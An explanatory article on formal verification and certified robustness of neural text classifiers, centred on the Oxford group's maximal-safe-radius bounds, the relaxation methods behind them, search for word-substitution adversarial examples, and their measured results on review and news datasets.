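# Certified robustness and guaranteed explanations for text classifiers and language models: the Oxford work

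## What does it mean to certify a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one category from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news items into sport, science and world affairs. Certifying a classifier means proving that its answer for a given text stays the same under every change in a stated set, such as all replacements of a word with one of its synonyms. The proof is called a certificate, and the set of altered texts it covers is called the perturbation set.

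The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that hardware or software meets a specification. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford applied it to networks that classify images and then, from 2020, to networks that classify text.

### Words as vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so a word embedding first maps each word of a finite vocabulary to a vector of *d* real numbers. A text of *m* words becomes a list of *m* × *d* numbers. For example, a 25-word review in a 50-dimensional embedding is a single point in a space of 1,250 dimensions. The network turns that point into one score per category and predicts the category with the highest score.

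Embeddings place related words close together, but which words count as related depends on the training. An embedding built from the contexts words appear in may put "good" near "bad", since both fit the same sentences. One trained together with a sentiment classifier tends to place them farther apart.

Work in this field commonly uses two measures of the distance between vectors. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their components. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any one component. If two vectors differ by 0.3 in one component, by 0.4 in another and nowhere else, their L2 distance is 0.5 and their L-infinity distance is 0.4. The points within L2 distance ε of a vector form a ball of radius ε, while those within L-infinity distance ε form a cube with sides of length 2ε. The cube is far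 larger than the ball when there are many dimensions. In 50 dimensions, for example, its corners are about 7ε from the centre in L2 distance. Interpreting a radius therefore requires knowing both the distance measure and the number of dimensions.

Classifiers of this kind can fail on very small edits. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that rated the review "this is art paying homage to art" positive, but rated it negative when "graffiti" replaced "art". The altered review is an adversarial example, meaning an input whose category changes after a small edit that should have left it the same. The standard illustration is a swap of synonyms, such as "odd" for "strange". But "graffiti" is hardly a synonym of "art", and one could argue that the altered review is less flattering. A certificate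 takes as given someone's decision about which replacements should be harmless.

### Testing and proving

Testing means running the classifier on some of the altered texts and checking whether its prediction changes. A single changed prediction refutes the claim that the classifier is stable over the whole set, but unchanged predictions don't prove it, because the prediction could still change on a text that wasn't tested.

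If the set of possible texts were small, one could test the classifier on all of them. Suppose ten words in a review each have eight acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, each position has nine options, so there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible texts. At a thousand classifications per second, testing them all would take about forty days. A million random tests would cover about 0.03 per cent of them. With twenty such words, there are 9^20, or roughly 1.2 × 10^19, possible texts, which is too many to test one by one.

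A proof avoids the count by treating a whole region of the embedding space at once. Write *x* for the embedded text, *N* for the network, *N_i* for its score for category *i*, and *S* for the perturbation set. The claim to prove is:

for every *x′* in *S*: argmax_i *N_i*(*x′*) = argmax_i *N_i*(*x*)

where argmax_i picks out the category with the highest score. If *S* is a region that contains every combination of the substitutes' vectors, one proof covers all 3.5 billion texts. The region also contains infinitely many points that correspond to no text at all, and this has a cost. The network may change its answer only at such points, in which case the claim is false for the region although every real substitution is harmless.

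The formula applies to a single text, so a certificate for one review does not cover any other. To measure a whole classifier, researchers average over many texts or report the share of texts for which the proof succeeds. The formula also compares the network's prediction only with its own earlier prediction, not with the correct category, so a review that the network misclassifies can have a valid certificate for the wrong category. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explained that they settled for this kind of invariance because there is no formal specification of what a picture shows, beyond the judgement of the people who look at it. There is no such specification of what a review means either.

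### Soundness, completeness and the price of exact answers

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. It is sound if no point in a region it reports as safe changes the prediction, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, divide existing tools into complete verifiers and incomplete ones, which may return "unknown". Soundness matters more to anyone who relies on certificates, because an unsound verifier may confirm false claims, while an incomplete one fails to confirm some true ones. Some methods deliberately give up strict soundness and accept a small chance of a false certificate, typically 0.01 per cent according to Casadio and colleagues.

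Even when an algorithm has been proven sound, the code that implements it can go wrong, for instance through rounding. Results from an annual competition for verifiers give some idea of how often this happens. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result among more than three thousand solved problems, while an unfinished prototype had 955.

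Completeness has a different drawback, which is the time it takes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The proof shows that such a network can encode 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem in logic. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

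Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms *q₁*, *q₂* and *q₃*, a single ReLU is enough to compute

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q₁* + *q₂* + *q₃*))

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. Add up the *y* values of all *n* clauses, and the total reaches *n* only when the assignment satisfies every clause. Further ReLUs can rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. The question "does any permitted input make this network output *n*?" then has the same answer as the original logic problem. A fast and exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and no known algorithm solves every instance of 3-SAT in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The competition now uses this construction to catch faulty verifiers: one of its benchmarks turns 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks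 for which the right answer is available in advance.

Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. Each ReLU has two states, so a naive exact method may have to check up to 2^n cases for *n* ReLUs. Katz and colleagues studied prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, for which 2^n has 91 digits. Their algorithm needed far fewer cases because most of the splits turned out to be unnecessary, but its running time still rose steeply with the size of the region. For one test point, a proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. Those networks have five inputs, whereas a short review in a 50-dimensional embedding has 1,250.

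Tools have improved a great deal since then, but they still have limits. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image networks whose training was meant to make them provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN settled about 95 per cent of 60,000 robustness questions and ran out of time on 2,994. For one of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14 per cent of the questions. The competition's only sentence-classification benchmark uses a much smaller network, with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifiers check only the small classifier that takes that vector as input.

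Most work on text therefore uses sound but incomplete methods, which compute a cautious estimate of everything the network could output over the region instead of the exact answer. If the prediction stays the same across the whole estimate, the region is safe. If it does not, the network may be unstable there or the estimate may be too loose, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a weakness without a counterexample.

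### The Oxford papers

The Oxford work begins with a 2017 verification conference paper on image classifiers by Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu. Their method takes one image and a region around it in which a human would see the same object, and counts the decision as safe if no permitted manipulation inside the region changes the class. Colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a finite number of steps can cover the region, and a search can in principle be exhaustive. The group's tool, DLV, carries out this search through the network layer by layer. Huang and colleagues showed that the procedure is sound, and that it is complete if the steps are fine enough that no class change between neighbouring points goes undetected.

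Katz and colleagues objected that a clean result holds only if the finite set of points faithfully represents the continuous region. The objection matters little for pixels, since an 8-bit image has nothing between one value and the next, but it matters more in the deeper layers, where the values are real numbers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) traces later work in the same line. That work derived suitable step sizes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. It also made the search easier by using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the promising branches of a large tree of options.

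Certifying a text classifier, like certifying an image classifier, means proving that the predicted class stays the same everywhere within a given radius of one input. For text, the input is represented by word vectors instead of pixels. Unlike pixel values, the components of a word vector have no smallest step. A slightly altered word vector also usually corresponds to no word, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image. That is one reason members of the group later doubted that robustness within a radius was the right kind for language.

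Emanuele La Malfa, whose doctorate Kwiatkowska supervised, is the first author of all the text papers. The 2020 paper, written with Min Wu and others, concerns the maximal safe radius, the largest distance an input can move in any permitted direction without a change of class. Because of the NP-hardness result, La Malfa and colleagues looked for bounds on this distance instead of its exact value. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words that, if left unchanged, keeps the prediction the same however the other words vary within given limits. This is harder than checking robustness once, because the search has to check many candidate sets. One of the two verifiers they used for these checks, Marabou, was developed from Reluplex.

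Two more critical papers followed. In *The King is Naked*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argued that researchers had adopted the image-based notion of robustness for text although it covers only a narrow range of linguistic phenomena. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2022) found that the grammatical structure readable from a language model's internal vectors is brittle under word swaps designed to leave the grammar intact. The period ends with La Malfa's doctoral thesis, *On robustness for natural language processing* (2023).

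*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) discusses models that customers can query through an interface but cannot download or inspect. It came from a different collaboration, whose nine authors include Nigel Shadbolt and Michael Wooldridge, both at Oxford, but not Kwiatkowska. Customers' lack of access to the models limits where the earlier methods can be used, because computing a certificate from a network's layers requires the network's weights.

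## How can one bound the distance at which a prediction changes?

The method of La Malfa and colleagues begins with a choice of which words in a text may change. Write *I* for the set of their positions. In a 25-word review, *I* might contain only position 7, or positions 7 and 12, or all 25. If *x* is the embedded text, *x_I* is the part of it that belongs to the chosen positions. The altered texts then form a ball around *x*:

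Ball(*x*, ε) = all *x′* in [0, 1]^(*m*×*d*) with ‖*x_I* − *x′_I*‖_p ≤ ε and *x′* = *x* at every position outside *I*

The symbol ‖·‖_p stands for the chosen distance measure, L2 or L-infinity. The vectors of the chosen words may move by up to ε in total, while the other words stay fixed. The components lie between 0 and 1 because each dimension of the embedding is rescaled to that range, so every word in the vocabulary lies inside a box with sides of length 1.

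The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which every point in this ball has the same predicted class as *x*. It equals the distance from *x* to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Min Wu, Matthew Wicker, Kwiatkowska and others had already used a game-based search to compute lower and upper bounds on such a radius for images, in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018).

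La Malfa and colleagues divide the radius by the diameter *D* of the embedding, because the same radius is a larger change in a small space than in a large one. *D* is the greatest distance that the chosen words could move without leaving the box. For one word, their tables use the distance between opposite corners of the box, which is 1 in L-infinity and √*d* in L2 for a *d*-dimensional embedding, or about 7.07 when *d* is 50.

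If the normalised radius is above 1, the ball contains the whole box. The box contains every word in the vocabulary, so replacing the chosen words with any others, even antonyms or nonsense, cannot change the class. (The ball is defined to stop at the boundary of the box, but the computed bounds can exceed 1 because their formulas ignore that boundary.) This robustness is not always desirable. A sentiment classifier that gives the same answer when "awful" replaces "good" may be basing its decision on many other words, or it may be failing to detect the review's sentiment.

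The radius is hard to compute exactly, and hard even to approximate with a guarantee. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved this for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between components, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99 ln *n* of the true radius for a network with *n* neurons. With 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. La Malfa and colleagues instead compute a lower bound by proof and an upper bound by search.

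### Intervals

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove that a ball is safe. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes it for image networks. Each input component that is allowed to change gets a range from ε below its original value to ε above it. For a fixed component, both ends of the range equal the original value. The method then works forward through the network, computing the lowest and highest value each neuron could take given the ranges in the previous layer.

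For a layer that computes weighted sums, with weight matrix *W* and constants *b*, it is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ and its half-width *r*:

μ_new = *W*μ + *b*,  *r*_new = |*W*| *r*

where |*W*| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one can simply apply it to both ends of the range. An input between −1 and 3 gives an output between 0 and 3. At the last layer, the ball is safe if the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

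The price of this speed is that the method treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose a small network has one input *t*, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. Two ReLUs compute *h₁* = max(0, *t*) and *h₂* = max(0, *t* + 1), and the network predicts "positive" whenever

*f* = *h₂* − *h₁* + 0.5

is above zero. The range of *h₁* is 0 to 3 and that of *h₂* is 0 to 4, so interval arithmetic puts *f* between −2.5 and 4.5 and cannot certify the prediction. In fact *f* never leaves the range from 0.5 to 1.5. The value −2.5 would require *h₂* = 0, which happens only at *t* = −1, together with *h₁* = 3, which happens only at *t* = 3.

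Gowal and colleagues found that networks can learn to avoid this problem if the training loss includes the interval bound. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity radius of 0.3, they cut the verified error rate from the previous best of 19.32 per cent to 8.05 per cent. That rate is the share of test images for which a verifier could not confirm a correct and stable answer. La Malfa and colleagues, however, wanted to measure ordinary classifiers that had not been trained to be easy to verify, and interval bounds are often too loose for these.

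### Straight lines

Linear relaxation avoids much of the looseness by recording how each neuron depends on the input. It replaces each ReLU by two straight lines, one that never falls below the ReLU and one that never rises above it. If the ReLU's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *h*, Weng and colleagues use

*h*/(*h* − *l*) · *z* ≤ max(0, *z*) ≤ *h*/(*h* − *l*) · (*z* − *l*)

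For the range from −1 to 3, the slope is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The upper line, 0.75(*z* + 1), meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, where it equals 0 and 3. In between, it is above the ReLU, by 0.75 at *z* = 0 and by 0.5 at *z* = 1. The lower line, 0.75*z*, touches the ReLU at zero and is below it elsewhere. If *z* cannot change sign, no relaxation is needed, because the ReLU is then a single straight line, either *z* or 0, over the whole range.

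The two lines need not be parallel, and *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) lets the lower line have its own slope. For the range from −1 to 3, the lower line could be *z* itself, which is exact for positive inputs and off by 1 at *z* = −1. The area between the lines then shrinks from 3 to 2. On a four-layer image network, choosing the slopes adaptively raised the average certified L-infinity radius from 0.0406 to 0.0491.

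The small network above shows what the lines achieve. Since *t* is never below −1, *h₂* equals *t* + 1 exactly. The output subtracts *h₁*, so a lower bound on *f* requires an upper bound on *h₁*, which is 0.75(*t* + 1). Putting the two together gives

*f* ≥ (*t* + 1) − 0.75(*t* + 1) + 0.5 = 0.25(*t* + 1) + 0.5 ≥ 0.5

and the prediction is certified. Most of the *t* in one term cancels the *t* in the other, which cannot happen once each neuron has become a bare pair of numbers. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) makes the same point in general terms: linear bounds come out tighter because they first bound the whole network by linear functions and only then compute a range for the output. There are exceptions. For a single ReLU with inputs from −1 to 3, the line 0.75*z* gives a lowest value of −0.75, whereas the interval method gives the correct value of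 0.

### From the output back to the words

In a network with many layers, CNN-Cert starts at the output and works backwards. A class score is a weighted sum of the last layer of ReLUs. To bound the score from below, the tool replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight by its lower line and each one that has a negative weight by its upper line. What remains is a weighted sum of the inputs to those ReLUs. These inputs are themselves weighted sums of the ReLUs one layer earlier, so the tool can repeat the replacement until it reaches the word vectors. The result has the form

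score(*x′*) ≥ *a*·*x′* + *c* for every *x′* in the ball

with one coefficient in *a* for each component of the input. The right-hand side is a plain linear function, and its smallest value over the ball is

*a*·*x* + *c* − ε‖*a_I*‖_q, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1

For an L-infinity ball, *q* is 1, and ‖*a_I*‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because every component can move by the full ε in its own worst direction. For an L2 ball, *q* is 2, and ‖*a_I*‖_q is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector. An upper bound on the score of a rival class works the same way, with the lines exchanged and the last term added.

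The original tools let the whole input vary. La Malfa and colleagues fix the dimensions that belong to words outside *I*, so only the coefficients of the chosen words enter the term with ε. Fixing these dimensions also narrows the ranges of the inputs to the ReLUs, so fewer ranges cross zero and fewer ReLUs need relaxing.

The lines depend on the range of each ReLU's input, so CNN-Cert computes these ranges first. It treats the first layers as a complete network, bounds their output by the same procedure, then adds a layer and repeats. The ranges widen as ε grows, so the final bound is not linear in ε and one cannot solve directly for the largest safe ε. CNN-Cert therefore uses binary search. If the lowest score of the predicted class stays above the highest score of each rival at a given radius, it tries a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. Any radius that passes this test is a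 valid lower bound on the maximal safe radius, so stopping the search early gives a smaller but still valid certificate.

### Two kinds of network

La Malfa and colleagues used two tools because they tested two kinds of classifier. A convolutional network slides small filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words at a time. CNN-Cert works with these filters directly instead of expanding them into one large matrix, which made it up to 17 times faster than the earlier method of Weng and colleagues. It also handles pooling, the step that keeps only the highest of several values.

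A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the words in order and carries a memory from each word to the next. Gates, which are neurons with outputs between 0 and 1, control by multiplication how much of the memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. An LSTM therefore contains products such as σ(*v*)·tanh(*z*), where σ and tanh are smooth S-shaped functions. Because such a product depends on two varying quantities, *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) bounds it with planes instead of lines, one above the product's surface and one below it. Horizontal planes at the product's highest and lowest values are always valid bounds, but POPQORN uses gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, to search for tilted planes that fit more closely. As before, the method passes the bounds back from the output to the words and searches for the largest radius at which they guarantee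 that the prediction stays the same.

Ko and colleagues also let one word vary at a time, the simplest case of the ball defined above. They did this for a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. In a question about a location, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest certified radius.

Such bounds can fall well short of the true radius. On a two-layer image network with 20 neurons per layer, small enough for an exact verifier, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average L-infinity radius of 0.0371, a little under half the exact value of 0.0830. The best attack succeeded at 0.0871.

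For larger networks, the exact distance is unknown, but it lies between the certified radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds. Ko and colleagues cut MNIST images into pieces and had LSTMs read them in order. With 4 pieces, the certified radius averaged 0.0202 and the attack needed 0.2546, about 13 times as much. With 14 pieces, the figures were 0.0099 and 0.3148, a factor of about 32. Each step adds another round of planes, so looser proofs probably explain at least part of this growth. The gap could be even wider for text, where even short reviews have more than 14 words. Certifying 1,000 inputs of 14 pieces took a day on a server with 16 graphics processors.

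### Searching for a change of class

An upper bound needs only one example. If the class changes for an altered text at distance *r*, the maximal safe radius cannot be larger than *r*. To find such texts, La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, the technique mentioned earlier for images. The root of the tree is the original text. Each node on the first level stands for changing one word, each node on the second level for changing that word and one more, and so on. The algorithm repeats four steps:

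1. It picks the most promising node at the edge of the tree, using a rule called UCT.
2. It adds a child to that node for each word of the text that the path to the node has not yet changed.
3. For each new child, it draws 1,000 random combinations of replacements for the words concerned and runs the classifier on each resulting text. It stores every text that changes the class, and gives the child a value based on how far the network's confidence in its original answer fell.
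4. It updates the values and visit counts of all the nodes on the path back to the root.

The UCT rule picks the node *n* with the highest value of

*Q*(*n*)/*V*(*n*) + α √(2 ln *V*(parent) / *V*(*n*))

where *Q* measures the fall in confidence, *V* counts visits and α is 0.5 in these experiments. The first term favours words whose replacement has already hurt the prediction, and the second favours words that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited "good" 15 times, with a first term of 0.30, and "film" 5 times, with a first term of 0.10. Their parent then has 20 visits. The totals come to about 0.62 for "good" and 0.65 for "film", so the search turns to "film" next, although "good" has looked more promising so far.

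In step 3, La Malfa and colleagues record the largest fall in confidence over the 1,000 samples rather than the average. If only one replacement in a thousand flips the class, the average barely changes, so a search that used it would miss a word whose replacement can change the prediction.

Replacements come from the words closest to the original in L2 distance, up to a limit of 1,000 or 10,000 per word. A filter then removes those that would break the grammar. It uses a standard software library to label each word's part of speech in context. It keeps a replacement that has the same part of speech as the original or another that fits, such as an adjective in place of a noun. The filter does not check meaning, so "graffiti" could replace "art". La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge this and leave semantic similarity to future work.

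For single-word changes, the tree offers little over brute force. In a 25-word review, taking 1,000 samples for each word requires 25,000 classifications, enough to test all of each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours. The tree becomes useful for changes to several words. Testing every two-word change in the same review would mean classifying 300 million texts, because there are 300 pairs of positions and a million combinations of neighbours for each pair.

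In theory, the probability that UCT chooses an inferior option tends to zero as the number of trials grows, but with a limited number of trials the search may find no class change for a word. In that case, La Malfa and colleagues use the diameter of the embedding as the word's upper bound, so a high average upper bound may partly reflect unsuccessful searches.

### A worked example

The two bounds are easiest to compare in an embedding with only two dimensions. Take a short review containing the word "good", and let only that word change. Write (*u*, *v*) for the vector at its position, and suppose the network's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" is

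3*u* − *v* − 0.6

The constant −0.6 includes the contributions of all the other words, which stay fixed. The prediction is "positive" when the result is above zero. The word "good" is at (0.8, 0.6), where the result is 2.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.2.

If each component may move by up to ε, the score drops most when *u* falls by ε and *v* rises by ε, for a total drop of 3ε + ε = 4ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 1.2/4 = 0.3, which is the certified L-infinity radius. The table shows three possible replacements.

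| Word | Vector | L-infinity distance from "good" | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.5 | safe and certified |
| tolerable | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.25 | safe but not certified |
| odd | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.4 | −0.3 | changes the class |

"Fine" lies within the radius, so the certificate covers it without anyone having to run the classifier on it. "Odd" changes the prediction to "negative" and gives an upper bound of 0.4. The maximal safe radius therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.4. "Tolerable" lies between these bounds, and the certificate does not cover it even though the replacement leaves the prediction unchanged.

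The lower bound of 0.3 is already the exact radius because the network is linear and needs no relaxation, so a better verifier could not raise it. The score is zero at (0.5, 0.9), which is exactly 0.3 from "good". The upper bound is higher because no word in the example lies at that point. In real networks, the gap between the bounds also depends on how loose the relaxation is and on any nearer class-changing words that the search missed. One cannot tell from the two bounds alone how much each contributes.

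The choice of distance also affects which words are certified. In L2, the divisor is the length of the coefficient vector (3, −1), which is √10, so the radius becomes 1.2/√10 ≈ 0.38. "Tolerable" is 0.36 away from "good" in L2, so it is now certified, because the round ball extends farther toward "tolerable" than the square does.

Letting a second word change shrinks the radius. If that word's two components had weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the L-infinity divisor would rise from 4 to 5 and the radius would fall to 0.24. The certificate would then cover more texts, because both words could change at once, but each word could move only a shorter distance.

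The normalised radius exceeds 1 when the rest of the text outweighs the word in question. Suppose the weights on *u* and *v* were 0.3 and −0.1 and the score at "good" were still 1.2. The radius would be 1.2/0.4 = 3, three times the L-infinity diameter of the box. The least favourable corner, (0, 1), would lower the score only to 0.92, so no word in any vocabulary could flip the prediction from this position.

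For a single free word, one could also run the classifier with each word of the vocabulary in that position. The vocabulary has 88,587 words in one of the embeddings that La Malfa and colleagues used. This would confirm that "tolerable" is safe. With two free words, there are 7.8 billion pairs to check.

### Counting changed words instead

A later method, *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023), measures distance by the number of changed words instead of in the embedding space, and allows only replacements from a list of synonyms. It checks every text with one changed word, then every text with two, and so on, until one changes the classifier's prediction. Each completed round raises the lower bound, while a separate search for class-changing texts lowers the upper bound. The set of texts is finite, so the two bounds must eventually meet, which linear relaxation does not guarantee. A user who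 stops early still has valid lower and upper bounds.

Sun and Ruan argue that earlier methods had limited applications because they worked only in the embedding space. A count of words is also easier to interpret than an embedding distance of 0.3. But the certificate covers only the synonyms on the list, and the number of texts to check grows quickly with each round.

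## What did the measurements show about text classifiers?

La Malfa and colleagues computed both bounds for classifiers trained on four datasets, two of film reviews and two of news. They trained more than 20 networks and kept them plain, to measure ordinary models instead of ones tuned for a particular task. The convolutional network had three layers, with 150 filters in the first, and the LSTM had 256 neurons in each gate. The averages below cover 100 texts per setting.

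| Dataset | Content | Classes | Average length (words) | Most words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | 2 | 231 | 100 |
| SST | short passages from film reviews | 2 | 17 | 25 |
| AG News | news | 4 | 37 | 49 |
| NEWS | news | 7 | 17 | 14 |

The networks used two kinds of embedding. Keras embeddings, named after the software library that supplies them, are trained together with the classifier and can have any number of dimensions. GloVe embeddings come from counts of which words occur together in large collections of text, and one version uses Twitter posts.

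### Certified distances

With Keras embeddings, the certified distance for a single changed word depended heavily on the number of dimensions. The table gives the average lower bound as an L2 distance, with its share of the embedding's diameter in brackets.

| Dimensions | SST accuracy | SST lower bound | IMDB accuracy | IMDB lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.623 (0.278) | 78.9% | 1.358 (0.607) |
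| 10 | 75.6% | 0.449 (0.141) | 78.8% | 2.134 (0.675) |
| 25 | 75.7% | 0.116 (0.023) | 78.0% | 1.234 (0.247) |
| 50 | 81.1% | 0.029 (0.004) | 78.0% | 0.394 (0.055) |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0.023 (0.002) | 77.8% | 0.310 (0.031) |

For some words in IMDB reviews, the lower bound exceeded the diameter, so replacing any one of them with another word from the vocabulary could not change the class.

The IMDB bounds are larger than the SST bounds in every row, and also with GloVe (at 50 dimensions, 0.018 of the diameter for IMDB and 0.007 for SST). La Malfa and colleagues attribute this to length, because many words contribute to the decision in a 100-word review, while a short review may depend on one or two. They also found larger bounds in texts where several words indicated the same class. The SST average seems to include the filler that pads short texts to 25 positions, since it uses about 2,500 measurements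 from 100 texts.

Some classifiers with large bounds had poor accuracy. On AG News, the classifier with the 5-dimensional Keras embedding had an average L-infinity bound of 0.072 and was right only 41 per cent of the time, while the one with 100 dimensions had an average bound of 0.011 and was right 78 per cent of the time. A classifier can be robust without being accurate, since one that gave every text the same answer would have an unlimited radius. On IMDB, accuracy hardly varied with the number of dimensions, so the classifiers with larger bounds were about as accurate as the others.

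The bounds shrink when several words may change at once. For the 50-dimensional GloVe embedding on AG News, the average L-infinity bound was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five. These values are close to 0.04 divided by the number of words, as expected if each word adds about equally to the worst-case drop in the score.

### What the search found

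The tree search looked for replacements that change the class. In the table below, all embeddings have 50 dimensions, and both bounds are shares of the diameter. The two middle columns give the shares of texts and words for which the search found at least one.

| Dataset and embedding | Lower bound | Texts | Words | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.986 |
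| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 39.7% | 5.1% | 0.951 |
| IMDB, GloVe Twitter | 0.020 | 47.0% | 7.7% | 0.926 |
| SST, Keras | 0.004 | 52.2% | 19.9% | 0.813 |
| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 81.1% | 37.4% | 0.646 |
| SST, GloVe Twitter | 0.008 | 78.1% | 36.3% | 0.653 |
| AG News, Keras | 0.002 | 50.0% | 15.6% | 0.852 |
| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 22.4% | 10.8% | 0.898 |
| AG News, GloVe Twitter | 0.007 | 21.4% | 6.6% | 0.937 |

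The upper bounds suggest that a word has to move across most of the embedding before the class changes, but this is an effect of the averaging, which counts every unsuccessful search as the full diameter, or 1. For SST with GloVe, that applies to 62.6 per cent of the words. If *u* is the average for the rest, then

0.626 × 1 + 0.374 × *u* = 0.646

and *u* is about 0.05. This is a calculation from the table, and it assumes that the "per word" figure is the share of words with a successful replacement, which the paper's caption leaves unclear. The appendix supports it. There, La Malfa and colleagues give the average distance for successful replacements alone as 0.385, and dividing by the diameter of 7.071 gives 0.054.

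In all their settings, this distance is between about 0.04 and 0.06 of the diameter, so the differences between the average upper bounds mostly reflect how often the search failed. The distances also depend on the search's design, because it tried only each word's nearest neighbours and could not have found a distant replacement.

This correction makes the gap between the bounds much smaller. For SST with GloVe, the average upper bound falls from about 90 times the lower bound to about 7 times. The comparison is rough because the lower bound is averaged over all words, and the corrected upper bound only over those the search could exploit. For IMDB with Keras, the lower bound averages 0.394 and the corrected upper bound 0.41, but the upper figure covers only 1.4 per cent of the words, so it doesn't show that the bounds nearly meet in general.

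The successful replacements are also unevenly distributed. For IMDB with GloVe, they affect 5.1 per cent of words but 39.7 per cent of texts, so in most reviews the search found none. Three AG News examples suggest that replacements succeed more often when the network is less confident. In a text classified with a confidence of 0.53, the search could change the class from 47 of 48 positions. At 0.75 it succeeded at 3 of 33 positions, and at 0.86 at none of 42. Some of the apparent fragility may therefore come from texts that the network classified with low confidence.

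The search succeeded more often when it could replace more words. With four words replaced, it changed the class of 97.6 per cent of SST texts with GloVe and 18.2 per cent of IMDB texts with Keras.

The lower bounds and the search do not always rank embeddings the same way. On SST, Keras has the smallest lower bound of the three embeddings, yet the search succeeded for about half as many words as with GloVe. This is probably because a word's neighbours in the Keras embedding tend to share its sentiment. The search tries only these neighbours, whereas the certificate must also cover points that match no word.

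### Do more dimensions make a classifier fragile?

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that robustness falls by one to two orders of magnitude when words are mapped to high-dimensional spaces. Part of this fall comes from dividing the bound by the diameter, which grows with the number of dimensions. Between 5 and 100 dimensions, the SST bound with Keras falls by a factor of about 120 as a share of the diameter, but only 27 in plain L2 distance. For GloVe on IMDB, the plain distance is almost the same at 50 dimensions (0.133) as at 100 (0.127), and for the Twitter version it rises from 0.143 to 0.177.

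There are theoretical reasons to expect input size to have some real effect. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard image networks before training, the sum of the gradients' absolute values grows with the square root of the number of inputs. These gradients measure how fast the network's training error changes with each input, so a small L-infinity change does more damage in a larger input. In the experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), larger images were also easier to attack, though the cause is still unsettled.

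If the square-root rule carried over to word vectors, going from 5 to 100 dimensions would shrink the L-infinity radius by a factor of about 4.5. On AG News, the bound with Keras shrank by a factor of 6.5, which is not far off. In L2, the rule predicts almost no change in the plain distance if the gradient is spread evenly over the components, so it cannot explain the 27-fold fall on SST. That fall could come from differences between the trained networks or from looser relaxations.

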